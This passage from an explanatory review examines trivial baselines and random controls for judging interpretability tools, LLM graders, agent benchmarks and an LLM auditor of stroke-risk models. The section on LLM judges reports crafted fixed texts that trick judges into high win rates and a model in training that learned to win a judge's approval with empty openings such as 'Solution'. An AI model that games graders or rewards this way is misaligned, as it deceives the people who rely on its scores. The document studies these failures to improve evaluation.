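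They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is the skill score with "always predict the average activation" as the baseline. When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds scored about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider fairly good, but those three found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%.

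In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four kinds now reconstructed the data equally well, with an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK had found 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These artificial features were independent of one another, which is unlikely to be true of a real model, and TopK's advantage did not clearly carry over to real activations.

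### Freezing parts at random

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built three controls, each with some of the learning taken out:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary is random and stays that way. Only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The detectors are random, so chance largely decides which texts activate each feature. Training can change only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.
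- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The dictionary starts at random and its directions can move a little. After each training step, the researchers pull back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

The idea for the last control came from watching ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, one autoencoder's explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved.

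The researchers trained the controls and the full version on the same 500 million tokens with the same settings. Besides reconstruction, they used three measures that other researchers had taken as signs of meaningful features. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of a feature from the texts that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. Half of the texts did, so random guessing scores 0.5. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and used it as a classifier, where random guessing also scores 0.5. For causal editing, they swapped feature values between tokens to make the model answer, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its other answers about Paris.

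The table gives results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored within 0.02 of the fully trained one on interpretability, but the frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

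Korznikov and colleagues say that the controls "match" the trained tool, which slightly overstates the results. Their headline figures use whichever control did best on each measure, and no single control kept up with the trained tool on all of them. Across three layers of two models, the trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Still, the gaps are small given how much the tools differ in what they could learn. On probing, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained version's improvement over guessing (0.192 of 0.221).

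A less prominent result is even more damaging to the causal editing score. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, one version of the frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing results no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. This is probably because the score averages whether the edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5.

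### What a tie with a control proves

If a tool with random parts gets a high score, a high score alone is not enough to show that a tool has learned meaningful features. The fully trained tool may still have learned some.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an autoencoder has found real features, and that autoencoders with real features pass some test 95% of the time. If autoencoders without real features behave like the random control and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). If autoencoders without real features passed only 5% of the time, a pass would raise it to 95%. So when an autoencoder does about as well as the random control, the probability stays roughly where it was before the test rather than falling towards zero.

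The soft-frozen control is only partly random, because it can still learn a good deal in training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen dictionary has practically no chance of containing a direction that matches an arbitrary true feature, because random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always close to right angles. This calculation covers only the starting directions and the small region around each one. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)) with any feature at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

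The controls also leave the language model unchanged. Its activations already reflect what it learned from its training text, so even random detectors will pick up some meaningful patterns, especially when there are 73,728 of them. Other researchers have instead applied ordinary sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes the two controls: a random autoencoder tests whether the score depends on what the tool has learned, while a random host model tests whether it depends on what the language model has learned. In several settings, the scores were also similar for random and trained host models.

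An edit that changes a network's output as intended may not show how the network normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing a direction with two parts. One part correlated with the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, along a route the model did not normally use.

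Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the frozen controls alongside any new design, repeating the runs, and assessing the gap between the design and the controls separately on each measure instead of giving an overall pass or fail.

### Benchmarks that cannot rank the tools

A measure can also fail because it is too noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds on SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. For single-feature probing, two scores from single runs had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gap between the fully trained and frozen-decoder versions in the table above is 0.03, on the same layer of the same model. Korznikov and colleagues reduced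 the noise by averaging three runs, but a single run of each version could easily have put them in the wrong order.

Two of the SAEBench measures had worse problems. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set where all the doctors are men. They then switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession and check whether its accuracy drops more than that of classifiers for other professions. When Chanin switched off 500 features in these tests, both scores fell during training, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

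Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the true features of artificial data, as a positive control that should have scored highest. On spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, 11 of 35 ordinary trained autoencoders scored higher than it did. The probing tests did better, as their scores mostly rose with the share of the true structure that an autoencoder had captured. But on the easiest version, nearly every autoencoder was more than 99% accurate, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

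Developers usually want to compare designs that differ only slightly, and the benchmarks are weakest at this. Chanin trained four similar designs three times each. On several measures, including single-feature probing and part of the causal editing test, each of the three rounds had a different winner. Running the benchmark once would have given a clear ranking that depended more on the random seed than on the design. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but even this separated close variants poorly.

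### Steering, detection and the choice of rival

Another approach is to test whether the features are useful, rather than whether they are real, by comparing them with a simpler method for the same job. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to bring a concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts, taken from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features, for each of four layers in two Gemma models.

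One of the rivals was the difference in means. It takes the average activation over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

To detect the concept, one multiplies each number in a new activation by the matching number in w and adds up the results. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of w to its activations. Another baseline for detection was a keyword count with fitted weights, which doesn't use the model's internals. Steering was also compared with simply asking for the concept in the prompt.

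The table gives averages over the four layers. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a language model's ratings for how well the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a light form of retraining) | not tested | 0.615 |
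| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Keyword count | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The autoencoder scored poorly at detection mostly because the wrong feature was picked. The other methods were trained on 144 labelled examples per concept, while the autoencoder's feature was chosen from its published label alone. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best feature in the dictionary, whatever its label, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words instead of broader ideas, contributed to the low score.

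The keyword count's score of 0.914 is a reason to doubt the test itself. A language model wrote the texts that contained the concepts, and Wu and colleagues say such texts have statistical biases that a word count can exploit. A tool that scores 0.917 on this test may have found a concept inside the network, but counting words does almost as well.

Choosing features with examples did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that a better selection method could still help. They matched features with the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active in most posts tagged "baseball" and few others would get the label "baseball". They also filtered for features likely to affect the model's output, kept the best 50 matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one.

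With these features, steering at several of the sites came close to the score AxBench reported for LoRA, and far above what Wu and colleagues had found for autoencoders. In one example, with an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" as "bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

The rebuttal is only partial, because prompting was still better. Its score also went up, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than the original labels. That makes the tie with LoRA hard to interpret, since the LoRA score comes from the old concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen did not measure it again on the new ones. But easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because the selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even when both kept their original labels. The method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B, and it is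 unclear why.

Jørgensen and Hansen also think that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a model to talk about baseball, and prompting works better for that. But prompting can't replace steering as a way to learn what a feature does inside the network, because successful steering is evidence that the label describes the feature's effect. They call steering with features "controlled damage", useful for research but less so in a product.

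### Probing under difficult conditions

Sparse autoencoders might be most useful where data is poor. If an autoencoder's dictionary already contains the right concepts, a probe using its features should need fewer examples and be less easily misled. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence follows logically from another. Chanin's most reliable measure comes from this work.

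They made the task harder in four separate ways. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers rare, flipped up to half of the training labels, and changed the test texts, for instance by translating them into another language.

For the first two, they imagined a practitioner who has a "quiver" of ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, and picks whichever does best on a validation set. They then added the autoencoder probes to the quiver and checked whether the practitioner's results on fresh test data improved. This avoids choosing the winner by its test score. With flipped labels or altered texts, validation results are no longer a good guide to test performance, so they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

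The autoencoder probes did not improve average results under any of these conditions, even in settings where the practitioner picked them for as many as 40 of the datasets. In one failure, a feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea.

Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why an earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. The earlier probes had pooled features over the whole text by taking each feature's highest value, whereas their own had used only the last token. On 60 of the datasets, pooling raised the autoencoder probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. The researchers then gave the ordinary probes a suitable form of pooling, a weighted average that learns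 which tokens to attend to, and allowed both kinds of probe to use either pooling or the last token. The autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, which means that more than half of their apparent wins had come from comparison with a baseline that used less of the text.

The sparse autoencoder features did lead to some discoveries. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of those labels were wrong. In another dataset, a punctuation feature could separate human writing from ChatGPT's, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. Logistic regression could have revealed both problems. But the grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, and thousands of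 features already have descriptions that people can browse, which makes such problems easier to find. Kantamneni and colleagues do not regard their results as a case against sparse autoencoders in general.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools use a language model instead of a dictionary to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. A user can ask which country the activations represent and get a fluent answer. That answer may come from the activations or from the text that produced them, which the user could have read anyway. The natural control is a language model that is given the text and the question but no activations. Nobody could recompute its answers by hand, but it certainly has no access to the other model's internal state.

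In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this text-only control on questions from earlier tests of such tools, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They also tested LIT, which retrains the describing model to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without retraining it. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six kinds of question, LIT was right 64% of the time, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only control 64%. On Ministral-8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%.

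The control may have had an easier job than the tools, because it was given the text while they had to work from activations. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave an ordinary language model only the reconstruction. That language model did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question. On currencies, for example, it scored 82% against LIT's 79%, though it did worse on athletes' sports, with 76% against 84%. So LIT could be working largely by recovering the text and then answering from its own general knowledge.

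This shows only that the tool could work that way. To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues set up cases in which the describing model had information that the model under study lacked. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's information. The tool can therefore attribute information to a model that doesn't have it, which is a more serious problem than a tie.

A better test needs questions that the text alone can't answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to create such questions while improving a tool of this kind in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. Training on these questions made the tool's answers more specific and improved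 its overall score.

Bauer and colleagues also found that a careless comparison can underrate the tool. When asked to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the tool scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation. With activations from the last 50 tokens it scored 2.10, which was better than the text-only control. When asked to detect flattery, it was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no". Yet its AUROC was 0.83, so how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no" did carry information about flattery. On some narrower tasks, however, the tool did not beat a simple linear probe even after extra training, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that people can often learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

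*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) applies a version of the same control to image generators, which start from noise and refine it step by step into a picture. Some questions were about details in the user's prompt, and others were about visual details the prompt did not mention. One control received only the prompt, and another received the prompt and the unfinished image. On questions about unmentioned details, the tool beat both controls at every step tested, which suggests that it extracted information from the activations that was not obvious from the prompt or the image. However, the controls were general-purpose models, so a fairer test would also train them on the same kind of question.

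## Trivial competitors for language models that grade or audit

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. In the benchmark AlpacaEval, the model under test and a fixed reference model both answer 805 everyday instructions. A judge model reads each instruction with the two answers in random order and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, so the reference model scores 50% against itself. Other judges give a single answer a mark out of 10, or decide whether it matches a reference solution.

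Open-ended questions usually have no official answer to check a judge against, but one can test the judge with a competitor that is known to be bad. A program that gives the same reply to every instruction hasn't answered any of them, so if it gets a high win rate, the judge must be scoring something other than quality. One can also compare the judge with a trivial rule, such as "pick the longer answer". If that rule agrees with people about as often as the judge does, the judge's agreement with people is weak evidence that it can measure quality. Disagreement between several judges can also reveal errors, but a trivial competitor needs only one judge.

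### Answers that cannot be good

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three popular benchmarks with a program that returned the same text for every instruction. The first texts contained self-praise or instructions to the judge to choose them. The judge, a version of GPT-4, gave these texts win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval, so it passed this first test. The researchers then wrote a text that led the judge to misidentify which parts of its input were the answers, and improved it with an automated search.

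| Benchmark | Fixed text | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (mark out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

This is closer to a security vulnerability than to poor grading of ordinary answers. The plain texts failed, so the judge did not normally reward empty answers, and the crafted text's success is little evidence of how it grades honest ones. The vulnerability still matters for a public leaderboard, where a high rank is free advertising. Hiding the exact wording of the judge's instructions did not fix it, and neither did filtering out statistically unusual text.

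A year later, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model had learned to fool a judge with empty answers that nobody had designed. The model was trained with rewards from a judge that compared each answer with a reference solution. Training collapsed when the model learned to write only a stock opening, such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting as correct.

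The researchers then tried ten content-free replies, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. On one set of factual and common-sense questions, Llama-3-70B accepted these replies 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and Claude 4 and o1 less than 1%. To fix this, Zhao and colleagues cut each of 20,000 model answers to its first sentence, labelled the results as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Two judges trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the content-free replies on the same questions, although the larger one still accepted some of them about 5% of the time on another set. The smaller one agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, so it had not learned to reject everything.

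Benchmarks for AI agents have had similar trouble. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that it passed only 6% of the retail tasks, so one part of a benchmark can be badly flawed while another is sound. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty chapter summary, even though the benchmark's own validity check had marked the submission as invalid.

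Some newer benchmarks score a trivial competitor and use the result to adjust their scoring. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, includes a script that presses random valid keys. After a first round, it tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that the script passed too easily. The script still averages 31 points overall, partly because it gets full credit for reaching the end of each experiment, so readers need that number to interpret any other agent's score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) scales its scores so that uninformative answers earn 0 and perfect answers earn 1, the same scaling between controls as in the gene example.

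*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, includes a check on invented "judges" that give every answer the same mark. None passed the benchmark's test of whether a judge can stand in for a human grader, which is some evidence that the test works.

Language model judges are often measured by how often they repeat their own verdicts, but a rule that always picks the first answer would score perfectly on this measure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including Qwen 3 8B, which behaved somewhat like this rule. It scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency, but one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

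### Length as a competitor to the judge

AlpacaEval's developers compared automatic judges with human judges on about 650 instructions, each with verdicts from four people. The last column of the table covers pairs of responses whose lengths differ by more than 30 characters.

| Judge | Agrees with the human majority | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 69.2% | 68% |
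| One person | 65.7% | 64% |
| "Pick the longer answer" | 62.2% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 59% |

Relative to the length rule, the GPT-4 judge has a skill score of 0.19 (1 − 30.8/37.8), and ChatGPT's score is negative. These scores can't get very high because people often disagree with one another, and a single person's score is only 0.09.

The length rule is much worse at ranking models. Its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. Nine models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a gap like this makes sense because many of a decent judge's errors cancel out over hundreds of instructions, while the length rule's errors always favour the same wordy models.

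Someone who knew only the lengths could predict 68% of the GPT-4 judge's verdicts on those pairs. Length may not have caused those verdicts, because longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pasting the same answer three times in a row. The tripled answers lost to the originals more often than they won, and so did answers padded with irrelevant detail. Answers that were longer because they covered more of the topic did better. The paper suggests comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

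### Removing length by regression

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term

The model term measures how good the model is relative to the reference. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional word counts for less than the one before. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the reference model than others. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted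 chance of winning over all instructions.

Suppose the fit gives a model term of −0.3 and a φ of 1, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the reference's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the log-odds of winning are −0.3 + 0.76 = 0.46, which is a win rate of 61%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.3 and the win rate is 43%, so the model looked better than the reference only because its answers were longer.

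The length correction made AlpacaEval harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An older GPT-4 model that wrote short answers climbed 20 places on AlpacaEval.

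The regression can't tell padding from useful detail, so it also removes credit for information that makes a response longer. It can also raise the score of a response designed to cheat. The correction raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Zheng and colleagues' fixed text from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short.

### How far length and style still move judges

Two studies from 2026 conflict on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for all 21 judges) between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. Soumik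 did the same for pairs with identical content in which one answer had markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose.

| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

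All five judges were among the 21, so the conflict probably comes from the method rather than the choice of judges. A correlation across ordinary answers mixes the effect of length with the effects of whatever accompanies it, whereas the constructed pairs are meant to isolate length. The near-zero correlations are also a little odd, because even an unbiased judge should often prefer longer answers if they tend to contain more. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their one set of grading instructions. But with 50 pairs, Soumik's length scores could be off by as much as 0.28, so only the top two are clearly different from zero.

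The bias towards formatting is larger and more widespread. Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of these pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. A rule that picks the answer with bullet points would therefore be a useful competitor alongside the length rule.

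Length can also push judges in opposite directions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. On school maths problems, the reward model DeBERTa preferred the correct answer 84% of the time when it was wordy, but only about half the time when it was concise. Another, AllenAI-Llama-8B, preferred the correct answer 56% of the time when it was wordy and 81% when it was concise. After the researchers tried to cancel out the effect of length inside the models, AllenAI-Llama-8B rose to 76% on wordy correct answers. DeBERTa fell to about 46% whether the correct answer was wordy or concise, slightly worse than guessing, so most of its apparent skill had come from length.

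Chance is an even simpler competitor for a judge than length. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the skill score with chance agreement as the baseline:

κ = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two graders would reach if they kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, to which they attribute the gap, can't be the whole explanation. With three equally common verdicts (A, B or tie), chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 85% figure excludes pairs that people rated as equal.

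One model can judge almost as well as another on matters of taste but be far worse at spotting errors. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, Mixtral 8x22B had a kappa of 0.39 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.49. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Mixtral had 0.27 and Claude had 0.88.

### Baselines that see only part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on test items with a supposedly essential part removed. In the dataset SNLI, for example, each item has two sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone shouldn't be enough to tell. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained a classifier on only the second sentences. It was still right 70% of the time, compared with 88% for the same kind of classifier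 trained on both sentences and about 33% for guessing. One likely reason is that the people paid to write the sentences tended to use particular words when they wanted a contradiction.

So a successful partial-input baseline exposes a shortcut in the dataset. Feng and colleagues argue that the converse doesn't hold. A baseline that fails rules out only the shortcuts it could have seen, and others may need both parts of the input. They demonstrated this by hiding code words in the sentences. A simpler version is a test in which a judge reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Suppose that, by some accident of formatting, the final full stops follow this pattern:

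| Question ends in a full stop | Answer ends in a full stop | Answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

If the four rows are equally common, a model given both the question and the answer can get a perfect score by checking whether their punctuation matches, without understanding the text. Baselines given only the questions or only the answers won't reveal this shortcut, because each will be right half the time, which suggests a clean test.

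Real data can have such patterns too. When Feng and colleagues gave their SNLI baseline one extra word, the last noun of the first sentence, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The baseline now solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong, which researchers would normally class as hard. In one case the noun was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying". The baseline correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

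The existence of a shortcut also doesn't prove that a particular model uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) addresses this question, and Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested it on judges that read a failed agent's log and identify the step that went wrong. One benchmark consists of runs with an inserted error. For one agent, a text-game player, a word-based classifier that read each step separately found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, reading whole runs, found it in 59%. An even simpler rule, which picks the last step that contains any reasoning, was right 99.7% of the time because inserting the error had caused the agent's written reasoning to stop at that point.

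Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, which made the simple rule useless. GPT-4.1 lost only 4 percentage points, so it had hardly relied on the rule. Judges trained on the benchmark's own labels had scored nearly 100% before the change and would have ranked far above GPT-4.1 on the leaderboard. After the change, they lost between 31 and 99 points.

The scoring method can also create a tie with a trivial competitor. On another benchmark, where the task is to name every agent at fault, blaming all the agents scored 49.2% with partial credit and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct sets, blaming all the agents scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. On a third benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw one step at a time each judged 82 of 163 failures correctly, but only 36 were the same failures. The classifier did better on inserted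 errors and GPT-4.1 on natural ones, so the tie came from the benchmark's mix of the two.

Sometimes a trivial rule scores well because the labels are flawed. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), replaying the run can confirm a decisive wrong step in only 11.1% of τ-bench failures. In the rest, the label mostly marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always blames the last step nearly always matches the label. On the confirmed cases alone, rules that pick a step by its position did little better than chance.

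### An audit with planted flaws

Auditing a model is harder to score than grading an answer, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, therefore planted faults themselves. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained eight models on the earlier patients, four to predict death within six months and four to predict death or dependency at six months. Each set of four consisted of a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (which adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few pairwise effects), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.

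They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

- **An underestimated group.** The model's predictions were too low for patients with a certain combination of features, by one unit of log-odds. That is enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** For example, being older lowered the predicted risk.
- **An implausible step.** The predicted risk jumped or dropped by one unit of log-odds above some arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

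This gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send made-up patients to the model and see the predictions, but not the model's internals. Its instructions were to explain the model and list its problems and any unexpected relationships, with no mention of planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. It missed only the weakest reversal, in which a disorder of visual and spatial perception lowered the predicted risk of death. It also wrote a mimic model for each audit. On average, these explained 97.6% of the variation in the audited models' predictions, while a human analyst's version explained 95.9%. GPT-6 Astra's mimics typically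 had 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, too many in either case for a doctor to take in at a glance.

The audits also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check against the model, 655 (60%) failed. To pass, a step or a departure for a group of patients had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a supposedly reversed factor had to lower the predicted risk on average. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail, so they looked into the failures afterwards:

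| Why the report failed | Number |
|---|---|
| The effect was in the model but too small | 412 |
| It held for some patients but not on average | 79 |
| The program could not find it | 164 |

Nearly all of the small effects were steps in the two kinds of model built from steps. The median size of these small effects was 0.15, which would move a 50% risk to about 54%. The 164 reports the program could not find are more worrying, though they are only 15% of the total.

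In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem listed. The first problem listed would therefore be a useful guide if users knew that their model was flawed. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem. In only 6 of those 21 runs did the first problem pass the check, and in 11 the program could not find it at all.

Liu and Yang tested whether the unexpected relationships also held in patients who had joined the trial later. GPT-6 Astra proposed 601 from the clean models, and 68 of them (11%) held, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. A plain regression scan of the training data did better, with 28 of 101 (28%), but its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and Yang first discarded every relationship that was not clear in the training data. After that, 34 of GPT-6 Astra's remaining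 103 held (33%) and 25 of the scan's 82 (30%), which is effectively a tie. GPT-6 Astra often proposed the same relationship for several models. When each is counted once per outcome, 19 of its relationships held, and the scan had also found 16 of those.

### Why the script's perfect score is partly built in

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to audit the same models. It found all 24 planted flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. At first sight, this simple program outperformed one of the most capable language models available.

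But the script had help that one written by someone who didn't know the answers would not have had. The authors knew which three kinds of flaw they had planted, and the script searched for exactly those. It also had a list of ten established risk factors with their correct directions, so it could spot a reversal by finding a listed factor that lowered the predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. The script measured problems the same way the check did and used thresholds at least as strict, so its reports were very unlikely to fail it. An early version found none of the planted groups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and the authors improved it before the real test.

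The script is therefore more useful as a positive control than as a rival. It shows that the flaws were large enough for a short program to find, which makes GPT-6 Astra's 96% less impressive as a feat of detection. It doesn't show that a script could replace a general auditor, because the script might miss a fourth kind of flaw. GPT-6 Astra might miss it too, since it was asked to look for problems of the same three kinds, though it wasn't told that anyone had planted them. A fairer contest would use a kind of flaw that was unknown to whoever wrote the script and whoever wrote the prompt.

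## Disagreement with a baseline as a warning of error

Skill scores need a record of what really happened, and the lender doesn't have one when the applications come in. The loan officer can see only where the scorecard and the opaque model give different labels. Suppose this happens for 1,200 of the 10,000 applicants, a disagreement rate of 12%. The scorecard, as before, is wrong in 20% of cases. (Set aside the earlier figure of 1,500 model errors, which the lender could count only after the loans had ended.)

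### From disagreement to error rates

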